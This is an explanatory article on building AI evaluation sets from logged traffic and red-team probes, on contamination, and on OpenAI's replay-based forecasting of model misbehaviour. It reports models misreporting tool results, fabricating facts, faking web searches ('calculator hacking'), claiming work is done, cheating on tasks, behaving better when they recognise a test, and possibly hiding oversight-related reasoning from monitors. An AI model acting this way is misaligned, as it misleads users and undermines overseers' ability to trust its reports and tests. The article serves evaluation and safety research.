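# Building evaluation datasets from production traffic and red-team probes, with checks for contamination

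## What these test sets measure, and how overlap with training data distorts them

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text, called its training data, and writes replies to what users type. Developers test a new model before releasing it, usually with a test set, which is a fixed collection of evaluation items. Each item consists of an input and whatever a grader needs to judge the answer. A capability test might include a programming problem, which the grader marks right or wrong, while a safety test might include a request for help with a crime, where the grader checks whether the reply gives that help.

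Test items drawn from production traffic or red-team probes are closer to what a model receives after release than items developers invent. Production traffic is the conversations and agent sessions that real users have with a deployed model (an agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor). A red-team probe is an input that someone writes to make a model misbehave. Scores from either source can mislead if the items don't suit the question the test is meant to answer, or if the model was trained on them.

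### From logged conversations to a score

*Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, and state what they leave out, before they choose any items. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes.

When a test set is built from traffic, the next decision is which conversations are eligible, and every later result describes only that population. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data for model improvement. They excluded, among other things, enterprise accounts, employees' own chats and any conversation with a file attached. A failure that occurs only when people upload spreadsheets cannot appear in such a sample,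 however large it is.

The developer draws a sample from the eligible population. In a uniform sample of turns, every eligible conversation turn has the same chance of selection. Someone who sends forty messages in one conversation contributes forty turns to the population, while someone who asks a single question contributes one, so sampling by turn gives long conversations more weight than sampling by conversation would. Either unit is valid, but they produce different rates, so readers need to know which one was used.

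For each selected turn, the developer keeps the conversation up to and including the user's message, called the conversation prefix, and discards the rest. In replay, the candidate model, the one under test before release, writes the next reply to a stored prefix. Its reply replaces the old model's, so the user's later messages, which responded to the old reply, no longer apply. Replay shows how the candidate model answers in a realistic context, but not how the conversation would have developed.

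Personal data is removed before the text enters any test. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying information, and they published only aggregate rates. This protects users, but it also means that nobody outside the company can read the items to check the labels.

The developer also needs a grader, a model or person that labels whether a reply shows a given behaviour. A model grader works from a written prompt that describes the behaviour, often with a rubric of criteria for each score. It is sensible to freeze the grading instructions before anyone sees the candidate's results. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes a number can adjust the definition of the behaviour until the number improves, perhaps without noticing. Frozen instructions also let the developer grade real traffic the same way after release and compare the forecast with the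 outcome.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This check matters a lot when the behaviour being measured is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 show some behaviour, and the grader catches all 10 but also flags one in every 10,000 replies that don't show it. The grader will flag about 20 replies, half of them wrongly, so the reported rate will be about double the true one. Being right about 99.99% of the replies that don't show the behaviour is therefore not accurate enough to measure its rate.

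The last step is to run the candidate model on every item, under settings as close as possible to those of the live product, and count the results. If the grader flags K of N replies in a uniform sample, K/N estimates the prevalence of the behaviour, which is the share of replies in a stated population of traffic that show it. In a capability test, the number of correct answers divided by N gives accuracy.

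Red-team probes go through similar stages, except that there is no log to sample. The developer chooses the harms of interest, writes or collects requests for them, and often transforms the requests to get past the model's refusals, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that a judge (here called a grader) counts as successful.

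### How often a model fails, and whether anyone can make it fail

A developer wants to know how often a behaviour will occur once people use the model, and whether someone who tries hard enough can make it occur at all. No single sample measures both well.

Measuring how often a model fails requires a representative sample, one whose mix of inputs matches the mix in use. A uniform sample of recent traffic comes close, apart from the exclusions and any change in what users ask between logging and release. Finding out whether a failure is possible requires a selected sample, made of items that someone picked because they seemed likely to provoke one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the replay method, describes the same division, with targeted tests for very rare, severe failures and replayed traffic for the range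 of problems likely to turn up in ordinary use.

Confusing the two produces errors in both directions. Suppose 30 attacks on a hypothetical list of 200 succeed. The attack success rate is 15%, but this does not mean that 15% of users, or even 15% of malicious users, would receive a harmful answer, because the denominator is a list that somebody wrote. Removing 100 attacks that never work would double the rate to 30% without any change to the model. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only when the quantities behind them are comparable, which depends on the range of attacks, the conditions and the definition of success.

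A uniform sample with no failures is not enough to show that a model is safe. Ordinary users seldom behave like determined attackers, so their messages are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. The sample can also miss rare accidental failures. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a test of one million will probably miss.

The source of the items doesn't determine what kind of sample they form. If a developer searches the logs for conversations in which an older model misbehaved, the result is a selected sample even though every item is real traffic.

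Capability tests have a similar problem. *New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually care about generalised accuracy. If the model answers each question once and the questions are a random sample from the wider population, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.60 and n = 1,000, this is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly three points either way. The interval accounts for random variation in which questions were sampled, but not for the model having seen some of them before.

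### What leaked items do to a score

Contamination is overlap between evaluation items and training data that can raise a score without raising the ability tested. It often happens by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that web-scraped training text can include a test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions, and that question-and-answer collections for later stages of training can contain items much like those in the test. Some developers also add test items deliberately to raise their leaderboard rank. Production traffic can also cause contamination, because permission to use a conversation for model improvement can allow it into both a test set and a training run.

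A model trained on test items learns the answers before the test begins, which distorts its results every time it is run on those items. An agent can also look up answers online during the test, even if it never trained on them. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Evaluators address it by restricting what the agent can access and reading its transcripts.

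Evaluators with access to the training data commonly search it for n-grams from the test set. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so "The cat sat on the mat" contains three 4-grams. Evaluators flag a test item as a possible leak if the training data contains long runs of its text. Requiring longer matches reduces false flags from stock phrases but misses more copies in which someone changed a few words. Thoroughly reworded items go undetected at any match length. Some authors put a canary string (a unique marker) in their test files so that developers can filter them out, but this helps only when copies of the text include the marker.

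How much does a leak matter? Let f be the leaked share of the items, g the model's accuracy on unseen items and m its accuracy on leaked ones. The score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − f)g + fm

Subtracting g from the score leaves the inflation, f(m − g). Suppose a fifth of the items leaked, so f = 0.2, and the model gets 60% of unseen items and 95% of leaked ones right. It then scores 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67, which is 7 points higher than it would have scored without the leak. On a test of 1,000 items, that is more than twice the three-point margin from sampling. Increasing the test to 10,000 items shrinks the margin to about one point, but the inflation stays at 7 points if the same fraction leaked.

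The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, but in the opposite direction, because leaked probes lower the measured failure rate. If a model misbehaves on 5% of fresh probes but only 1% of probes that were in its training data, and half the test set leaked, the measured failure rate is 3%.

Evaluators can discard the flagged items and score the rest, but an imperfect search leaves some inflation behind. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, derive the result. Write a for the share of clean items that the search wrongly discards and b for the share of leaked items that it misses. The score on the remaining items is then approximately

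[(1 − f)(1 − a)g + fbm] / [(1 − f)(1 − a) + fb]

which turns back into the simple formula when the evaluator discards nothing (a = 0, b = 1). In the running example, a search that misses a fifth of the leaked items and discards 5% of the clean ones brings the score down from 67% to about 61.8%. Most of the inflation has gone, though not all of it. The derivation assumes that the discarded items are no harder or easier than the ones of the same kind that remain.

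A leak can distort every score without changing the ranking. Suppose a second model with g = 0.80 was trained on the same leaked items and also gets 95% of them right. It scores 83%, so the gap between the two models narrows from 20 points to 16, but their order stays the same. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) makes the general point that inflated scores need not reorder a leaderboard. Uneven exposure is more dangerous because it can reverse the order. The weaker model's 67% would beat the 65% of a better model that wasn't trained on the items.

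### Why overlap alone does not prove inflation

Finding matching text lets an evaluator estimate f, but the inflation also depends on how much the leak helped, and it may not have helped at all. The training data may contain the question without its answer, or the passage the question is based on. The model may have retained nothing useful from a single copy among trillions of words, or it may have been able to answer anyway. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) accounts for this by defining earlier access to an item as contamination only if it gives the system a way to the answer that bypasses the claimed ability.

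Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define estimated performance gain as the score on the whole test minus the score on the items that look clean. In the notation above this is f(m − g), or 7 points in the example. They note that such comparisons after training establish only a correlation. The calculation uses g, the score on the unseen items, as a substitute for what the model would have scored on the leaked items had it not seen them. That substitute is wrong if the leaked items are easier or harder than the unseen ones.

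The leak inflates the overall score by f(m − h), where f is the fraction of items that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those items, and h is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. Each row of the following table is consistent with the same observations: 60% accuracy on unseen items, 95% on leaked items and 67% overall.

| Leaked items, compared with the rest | h | Score without the leak | True inflation |
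|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier | 0.95 | 67% | none |
| Equally hard | 0.60 | 60% | 7 points |
| Harder | 0.40 | 56% | 11 points |

Leaked items may plausibly be easy ones, since well-known facts appear all over the web and models tend to know them whether or not a test question leaked. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers both easy and hard leaked items. If the model would have answered the leaked items correctly anyway, the leak doesn't change its score. If it would have got them wrong, the leak turns them into correct answers, and removing them leaves an unusually easy test. Let h be the share of leaked items the model would have answered correctly without the leak. Measuring h directly would require training a second model in the same way but without those items, which is expensive for a large model. The paper therefore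 also considers estimating h, using another model's results on the same items as a guide to their difficulty.

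## A uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses Deployment Simulation to predict how often a candidate model will give bad replies in real use. The company replays a uniform sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the candidate, uses the rate of bad replies as its prediction, and checks that prediction after release.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they reply. Their main test was GPT-5.4, whose failure rates they forecast before seeing the outcome. They worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

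### From the log to a forecast

GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, since there was no Thinking model numbered 5.3. The researchers therefore replayed a uniform sample of user turns from GPT-5.2's logs with GPT-5.4. They write this as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that replies on the left and the model whose logs were sampled on the right.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. If it finds one worth tracking, they add it to the list and write grading instructions for it. They then freeze the instructions for every behaviour and use the share of replies that a grader flags as the forecast. Once the model is in use, they run the same graders on its replies to real users, which for GPT-5.4 meant replies from 7 to 21 days after release. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted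 direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 behaviours. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are misalignment behaviours, most of them forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to work on a task in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation, but for the misalignment behaviours it also read the candidate model's chain of thought. This is often necessary because a "fabricated fact", for instance, counts only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Williams and colleagues warn that such graders could start to miss cases if future models reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

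Replaying a single reply per conversation may seem too little, but in preliminary experiments the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### Who the sample leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise accounts, employees, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and Temporary Chats (a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history). They also excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, traffic from the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, and conversations with attachments, because their processing pipeline could not yet handle attachments.

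These exclusions could raise or lower the measured rates. Suppose the included conversations make up 60% of all traffic and show some behaviour in 10 of every 100,000 replies, while the excluded 40% show it in 20. The rate for the whole product would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per 100,000. A forecast of 10 from the filtered sample would still match the rate measured after release, because that measurement uses the same filter. So a good match is no evidence that the forecast holds for temporary chats or for people who upload files.

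Automatically removing personal data may also have a small effect, because the candidate model receives slightly different text from what the user wrote. A failure that depends on a name or address could disappear when that detail is removed.

The sample contains about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The other 700,000 come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers used them to measure what actually happened after its release.

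### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure how far off a forecast is by its multiplicative error, the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by 2×.

A ratio is unusable when one of the counts is zero, so the researchers use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). This is equivalent to adding half a case and half a non-case to the sample. For 40 flagged replies in 200,000, smoothing barely changes the rate, from 20 to 20.25 per 100,000. When there are no flagged replies, the smoothed rate depends only on the sample size. It is 0.25 per 100,000 for a sample of 200,000 and 0.5 for a sample of 100,000. Multiplicative errors for the rarest behaviours are therefore not very informative.

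Across 60 behaviour-release pairs, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×.

The high correlation is only weak evidence that replay forecasts well, because the rates of different behaviors vary so widely. GPT-5.4 concealed its uncertainty roughly 100 times as often as it mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and any forecast that gets differences of that size roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. Williams and colleagues publish 20 rates for GPT-5.4. If we use GPT-5.2's old rates to forecast them, without replay, the log-scale correlation is about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for replay. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

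Replay can be worth the effort only where a new model behaves differently from the old one. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
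| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The top row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and replaying GPT-5.2's conversations predicted this almost exactly. The prediction in the bottom row was the furthest off, for a reason explained below.

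Overall, replay predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours more accurately than the old rate did. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most when little else has changed. The comparison itself also explains part of the contrast, because the old rate is bound to be a worse forecast the more a behaviour has changed. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which behaviours have changed a lot. Still, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of 1.5× or more, which the old rate can't do.

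### The registered test, its amendment and the corrections

A preregistration is a dated record of predictions and planned tests that researchers file before they see the results, so that they can't pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on March 6, 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. Their primary hypothesis was that replay would forecast the 20 rates better than GPT-5.2's old rates would.

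For this test they did not use multiplicative error. They scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones with the negative log-likelihood per reply,

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

which is lowest, on average, when p equals the true rate. For each behaviour they subtracted the old rate's score from the replay's, so that a negative difference favours replay, and then averaged the 20 differences. To get a p-value, they flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average came out at least as favourable to replay as the actual one.

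In the final analysis, the average slightly favoured the old rates (p = 0.657). About two thirds of the sign combinations were at least as favourable to replay as the real data, so the test does not support the hypothesis.

The score weights common behaviours much more heavily than rare ones. A forecast of half the real rate is penalized about a hundred times as much when the real rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3. As a result, replay's gain on tool results and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains. Extremism barely affects the score, although the old rate was off by about 5× and replay came closer. Someone who cares mainly about rare and serious harms would want a different score.

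This analysis uses new forecasts filed on April 20 rather than the ones filed in March. The researchers made the replay more realistic after the release but kept the same behaviours, tests and measurement window. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real GPT-5.4 results until April 21, so the new forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, but too late to inform the release.

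After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they had registered for comparison. One affected the estimates from Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI builds from past failures. Replay still did better than those estimates after the correction (p = 0.047), though Williams and colleagues say not to treat this result as confirmatory. The other was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so the error made GPT-5.2's rate look like a far worse forecast than it was.

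| Replay against GPT-5.2's old rates | Behaviours where replay scored better | Mean difference (negative favours replay) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 | +4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.642 |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 | −7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.199 |
| Final analysis, with the old rate corrected | 11 of 20 | +3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.657 |

That one wrong number accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. The result is fragile because there are only 20 behaviours and a few common ones dominate the score.

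OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives replay estimates for the eleven kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower, because the replay leaves out the safeguards that operate around the model. In ten of the eleven categories, the rate that Williams and colleagues later measured was higher than the estimate. For harassment, the card implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 63.4. The card's estimates also had the wrong direction of change from GPT-5.2 in seven categories.

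Some of this may reflect changes in grading or sampling between the two documents, since they also disagree about GPT-5.2. The card implies 27.1 hateful replies per 100,000, and the paper reports 17.8. OpenAI concluded from the estimates only that very significant increases were unlikely. Hate roughly doubled and extremism rose more than fivefold, both from low starting points, so whether that conclusion was right depends on what counts as very significant.

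### Unrealistic replay or changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live product. It can also fail because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one, partly because the new model's own earlier replies steer them. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran an extra replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself (5.4 → 5.4). The model and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so any gap beyond chance must come from the replay environment. The gap between this replay and the original forecast comes from the conversations. As ratios, the two parts multiply:

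forecast / real rate = (5.4 → 5.2 rate / 5.4 → 5.4 rate) × (5.4 → 5.4 rate / real rate)

They can also cancel. If the older conversations halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast comes out right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5 with a perfect environment.

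Testing in an unrealistic environment can miss misbehaviour such as calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They report that their audit, applied to a simulated deployment, would have found it before release.

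For GPT-5.4, the rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 in the replay, while the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the conversations explain a factor of about 2.5 at most, so the environment must have suppressed the behaviour by a factor of at least 8. This makes it harder to find new failures as well as to forecast known ones. Among 200,000 replies, there would be about 70 cases at the real rate but only three or four at the replayed rate. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, it could easily have gone unnoticed in the audit.

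The researchers suspect the main fault was that the sampling pipeline differed from the one serving real users, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools that depend on the outside world, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

A developer can measure the environment error before the next release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI did this in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error for GPT-5.5 was 1.5×, and several individual errors were too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI also compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, rather than with the old model's real rates. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out.

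The replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and they contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI tested each behaviour at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so up to one in ten unchanged behaviours could appear to have changed. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had altered the pipeline too much since making them, so GPT-5.5 provided no second test of whether the method predicts real rates.

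OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two replays in the same way for coding agents. On 54,218 tasks from employees' use of Codex, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This is good evidence that the models differ on those tasks, but the card presents the result as a signal about risk inside OpenAI, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

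### How recent the conversations should be

The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from March 12 to March 26, so even the newest conversations were almost six weeks old when the measurement began. They chose a long window to broaden coverage and guard against seasonal swings, but later thought a more recent sample might have been better.

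OpenAI compared how much each behaviour's weekly rate varied while a single model was in service with how much it changed from one model to the next. At the median, the rate varied more under a single model. The change of model mattered more only among the behaviours that varied most. If rates drift that much within a couple of months, a sample from the last few weeks should resemble the coming weeks more closely than an older one.

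The drift has other possible causes, though. For example, OpenAI updates the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) while a model is in service. Fresher conversations would not correct for such a change unless the replay also used the new instructions. The researchers don't report rerunning the forecasts with a shorter window, so the size of the benefit from doing so is unknown. For GPT-5.4, it could not have been very large, because the age and origin of the conversations never accounted for more than about 2.5×.

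### How rare a failure the sample can catch

If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that a uniform sample of N replies contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so what matters is pN, the expected number of cases.

| Rate of the failure | Sample size | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (3 in 100,000) | 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
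| 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 | 95% |

If a sample is expected to contain three cases, there is a 95% chance that it contains at least one. Conversely, if N replies contain no cases, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N. For 200,000 replies, that upper bound is 1.5 per 100,000.

All of this assumes that the grader recognises every case. If it catches only half of them, the expected count halves and the 95% in the first row falls to 78%.

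Estimating how often a failure occurs takes many more cases than noticing that it exists. The standard error of a count K is roughly √K, so an estimate based on 10 cases is uncertain by about a third, and one based on 100 cases by about a tenth. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average. To measure rarer behaviours, a developer needs either to take a far larger sample or to oversample risky conversations and correct the estimate accordingly.

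Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for new kinds of failure. They preregistered a prediction that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new type of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. To derive this threshold, they assumed that there are at most 10 new types to find, and that the audit always recognises a new type that appears at least 10 times in the sample. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one type above the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold is the lowest rate at which a type has no more than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. That requires an expected count of about 20, and with N near 700,000 the rate is 20/700,000, or about 0.003%.

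The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type, as predicted. How much this proves depends mostly on the assumption that the audit never misses a type that appears 10 times. The only evidence for that assumption is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single, relatively common behaviour provides limited support.

The 0.003% threshold also applies to the 700,000 real replies that the researchers examined after release. For a replay of 200,000 conversations before release, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 20/200,000, or 0.01%, even with a perfect replay environment. A rate of 0.003% is not especially rare for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. A new behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replies would fall below the threshold but still appear about 2,000 times in every hundred million replies.

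## Whether replayed conversations and agent sessions look real to the model

A replay can forecast real behaviour only if the candidate model responds to a stored conversation as it would to a live one. It may not do so if it has evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise a test. OpenAI worries about a model that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested, since nobody could be confident that it would stay safe in real use.

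### How recognising a test changes the result

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This is a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 always recognised as a test would show about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without the warning.

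Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In a March 2026 post on how models reason about oversight, OpenAI points out that a model may correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an attempt to measure the effect by altering the model's internal activity. The researchers weakened three patterns that they associate with being under test, then ran audits in which another model tries to provoke misbehaviour. Weakening one pattern made the model mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Weakening unrelated patterns also changed how much the model misbehaved, in some cases by a similar amount,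 so the experiment only suggests that awareness of being tested reduced misbehaviour.

The aim is for the model to suspect a test about as often in a replay as in real use. That rate need not be zero, because real conversations sometimes look like tests too.

### Real, replayed and purpose-built inputs

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with replays of those conversations and with six groups of traditional tests. They used three measures:

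- Evaluation detection: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the finished conversation and classifies it as real traffic or an evaluation. This measures what the model can tell when someone asks.
- Verbalised alignment-evaluation awareness: a monitor reads the chain of thought and checks whether the model wrote, while working, that someone was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as it should).
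- Metagaming: a monitor looks for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. A model that follows a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is in a test.

| Input | Classified as an evaluation | Verbalised awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
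| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The scheming tests check for deception and sabotage, and the reward-hacking tests include impossible coding tasks that a model can appear to pass by cheating.

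Judging by its reasoning, the detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic were mostly conversations where people were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Recognition probably matters less for a mathematics test than for a safety test, because a model that recognizes a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, unless it deliberately underperforms. In the safety tests, the monitors judged that metagaming often affected what the model did. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average influence on decisions was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations and 0.05 in replayed ones. These scores are based only on monitors' readings of the transcripts. Williams and colleagues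 did not remove the reasoning to see what the model would have done without it.

The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests, which supplied more than half the samples and had a rate of 43.7%. The other 14 together average about 2%, and eight of them had no cases of open suspicion. Even 2% is about a hundred times the rate in real traffic, but a typical scheming test prompts open suspicion much less often than the pooled rate of 26.8%.

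Replayed conversations scored slightly lower than real ones on all three measures. With more than 200,000 samples on each side, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. They may arise because live tools sometimes fail in odd ways, which can make a model less likely to treat the situation as genuine. The largest gap is a factor of 2.6, in a behaviour that occurs in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 real replies, so it should have little effect on most forecasts.

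OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to distinguish replays from real traffic. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the detector had to tell real traffic from evaluations in general, not pick out a replay shown alongside a live conversation. It might have ignored subtle signs of replay because neither kind of conversation looked like an evaluation.

GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. Before a release, the candidate model reads earlier replies that a different model wrote, and the change of style might reveal that the conversation is a replay. In the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, the model's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. The replay figure is based on only about five cases, but it doesn't suggest a large increase.

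Both chain-of-thought measures miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. One of OpenAI's tests tempts a model to falsify logs. Metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% near the end of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming reasoning.

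It is also unclear how much of the realism depends on uniform sampling. OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests already use production traffic and don't have this problem, but the six groups in the comparison are purpose-built tests. Real conversations selected for difficulty might look just as natural.

### Replaying an agent's session

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run programs and contact other services. Each result depends on the state of those systems at the time. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and a service may return something different. Restoring the original state exactly is often impractical.

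If the candidate used the live systems, it might leak sensitive information or make damaging changes, the very harms the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator writes the response the real tool would probably have given.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The sessions were a uniform sample of those for which the company had the complete state of the code, so the results may not apply to work whose starting point is harder to recover. The simulator had four aids:

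- The original session. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt that result. The record also preserves temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. It becomes less useful as the candidate departs from the old model's route.
- The codebase at the matching commit, meaning the saved version of the code from the time of the session, along with any files not yet under version control. The simulator can run commands on this isolated copy and return their actual output, provided they don't need a network or other outside systems.
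- A searchable database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

To test realism, the researchers built a discriminator from GPT-5.4. They gave it the shared beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time with none of the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid tested separately helped, and the benefits appeared to add up.

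A rate of 50% means that this discriminator, on average, could not pick out the real session, though a stronger one might. The researchers had agents revise the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator more perceptive, so the result describes a simulator tuned against this discriminator. GPT-5.4 also served as the simulator, and a model may overlook flaws in text like its own.

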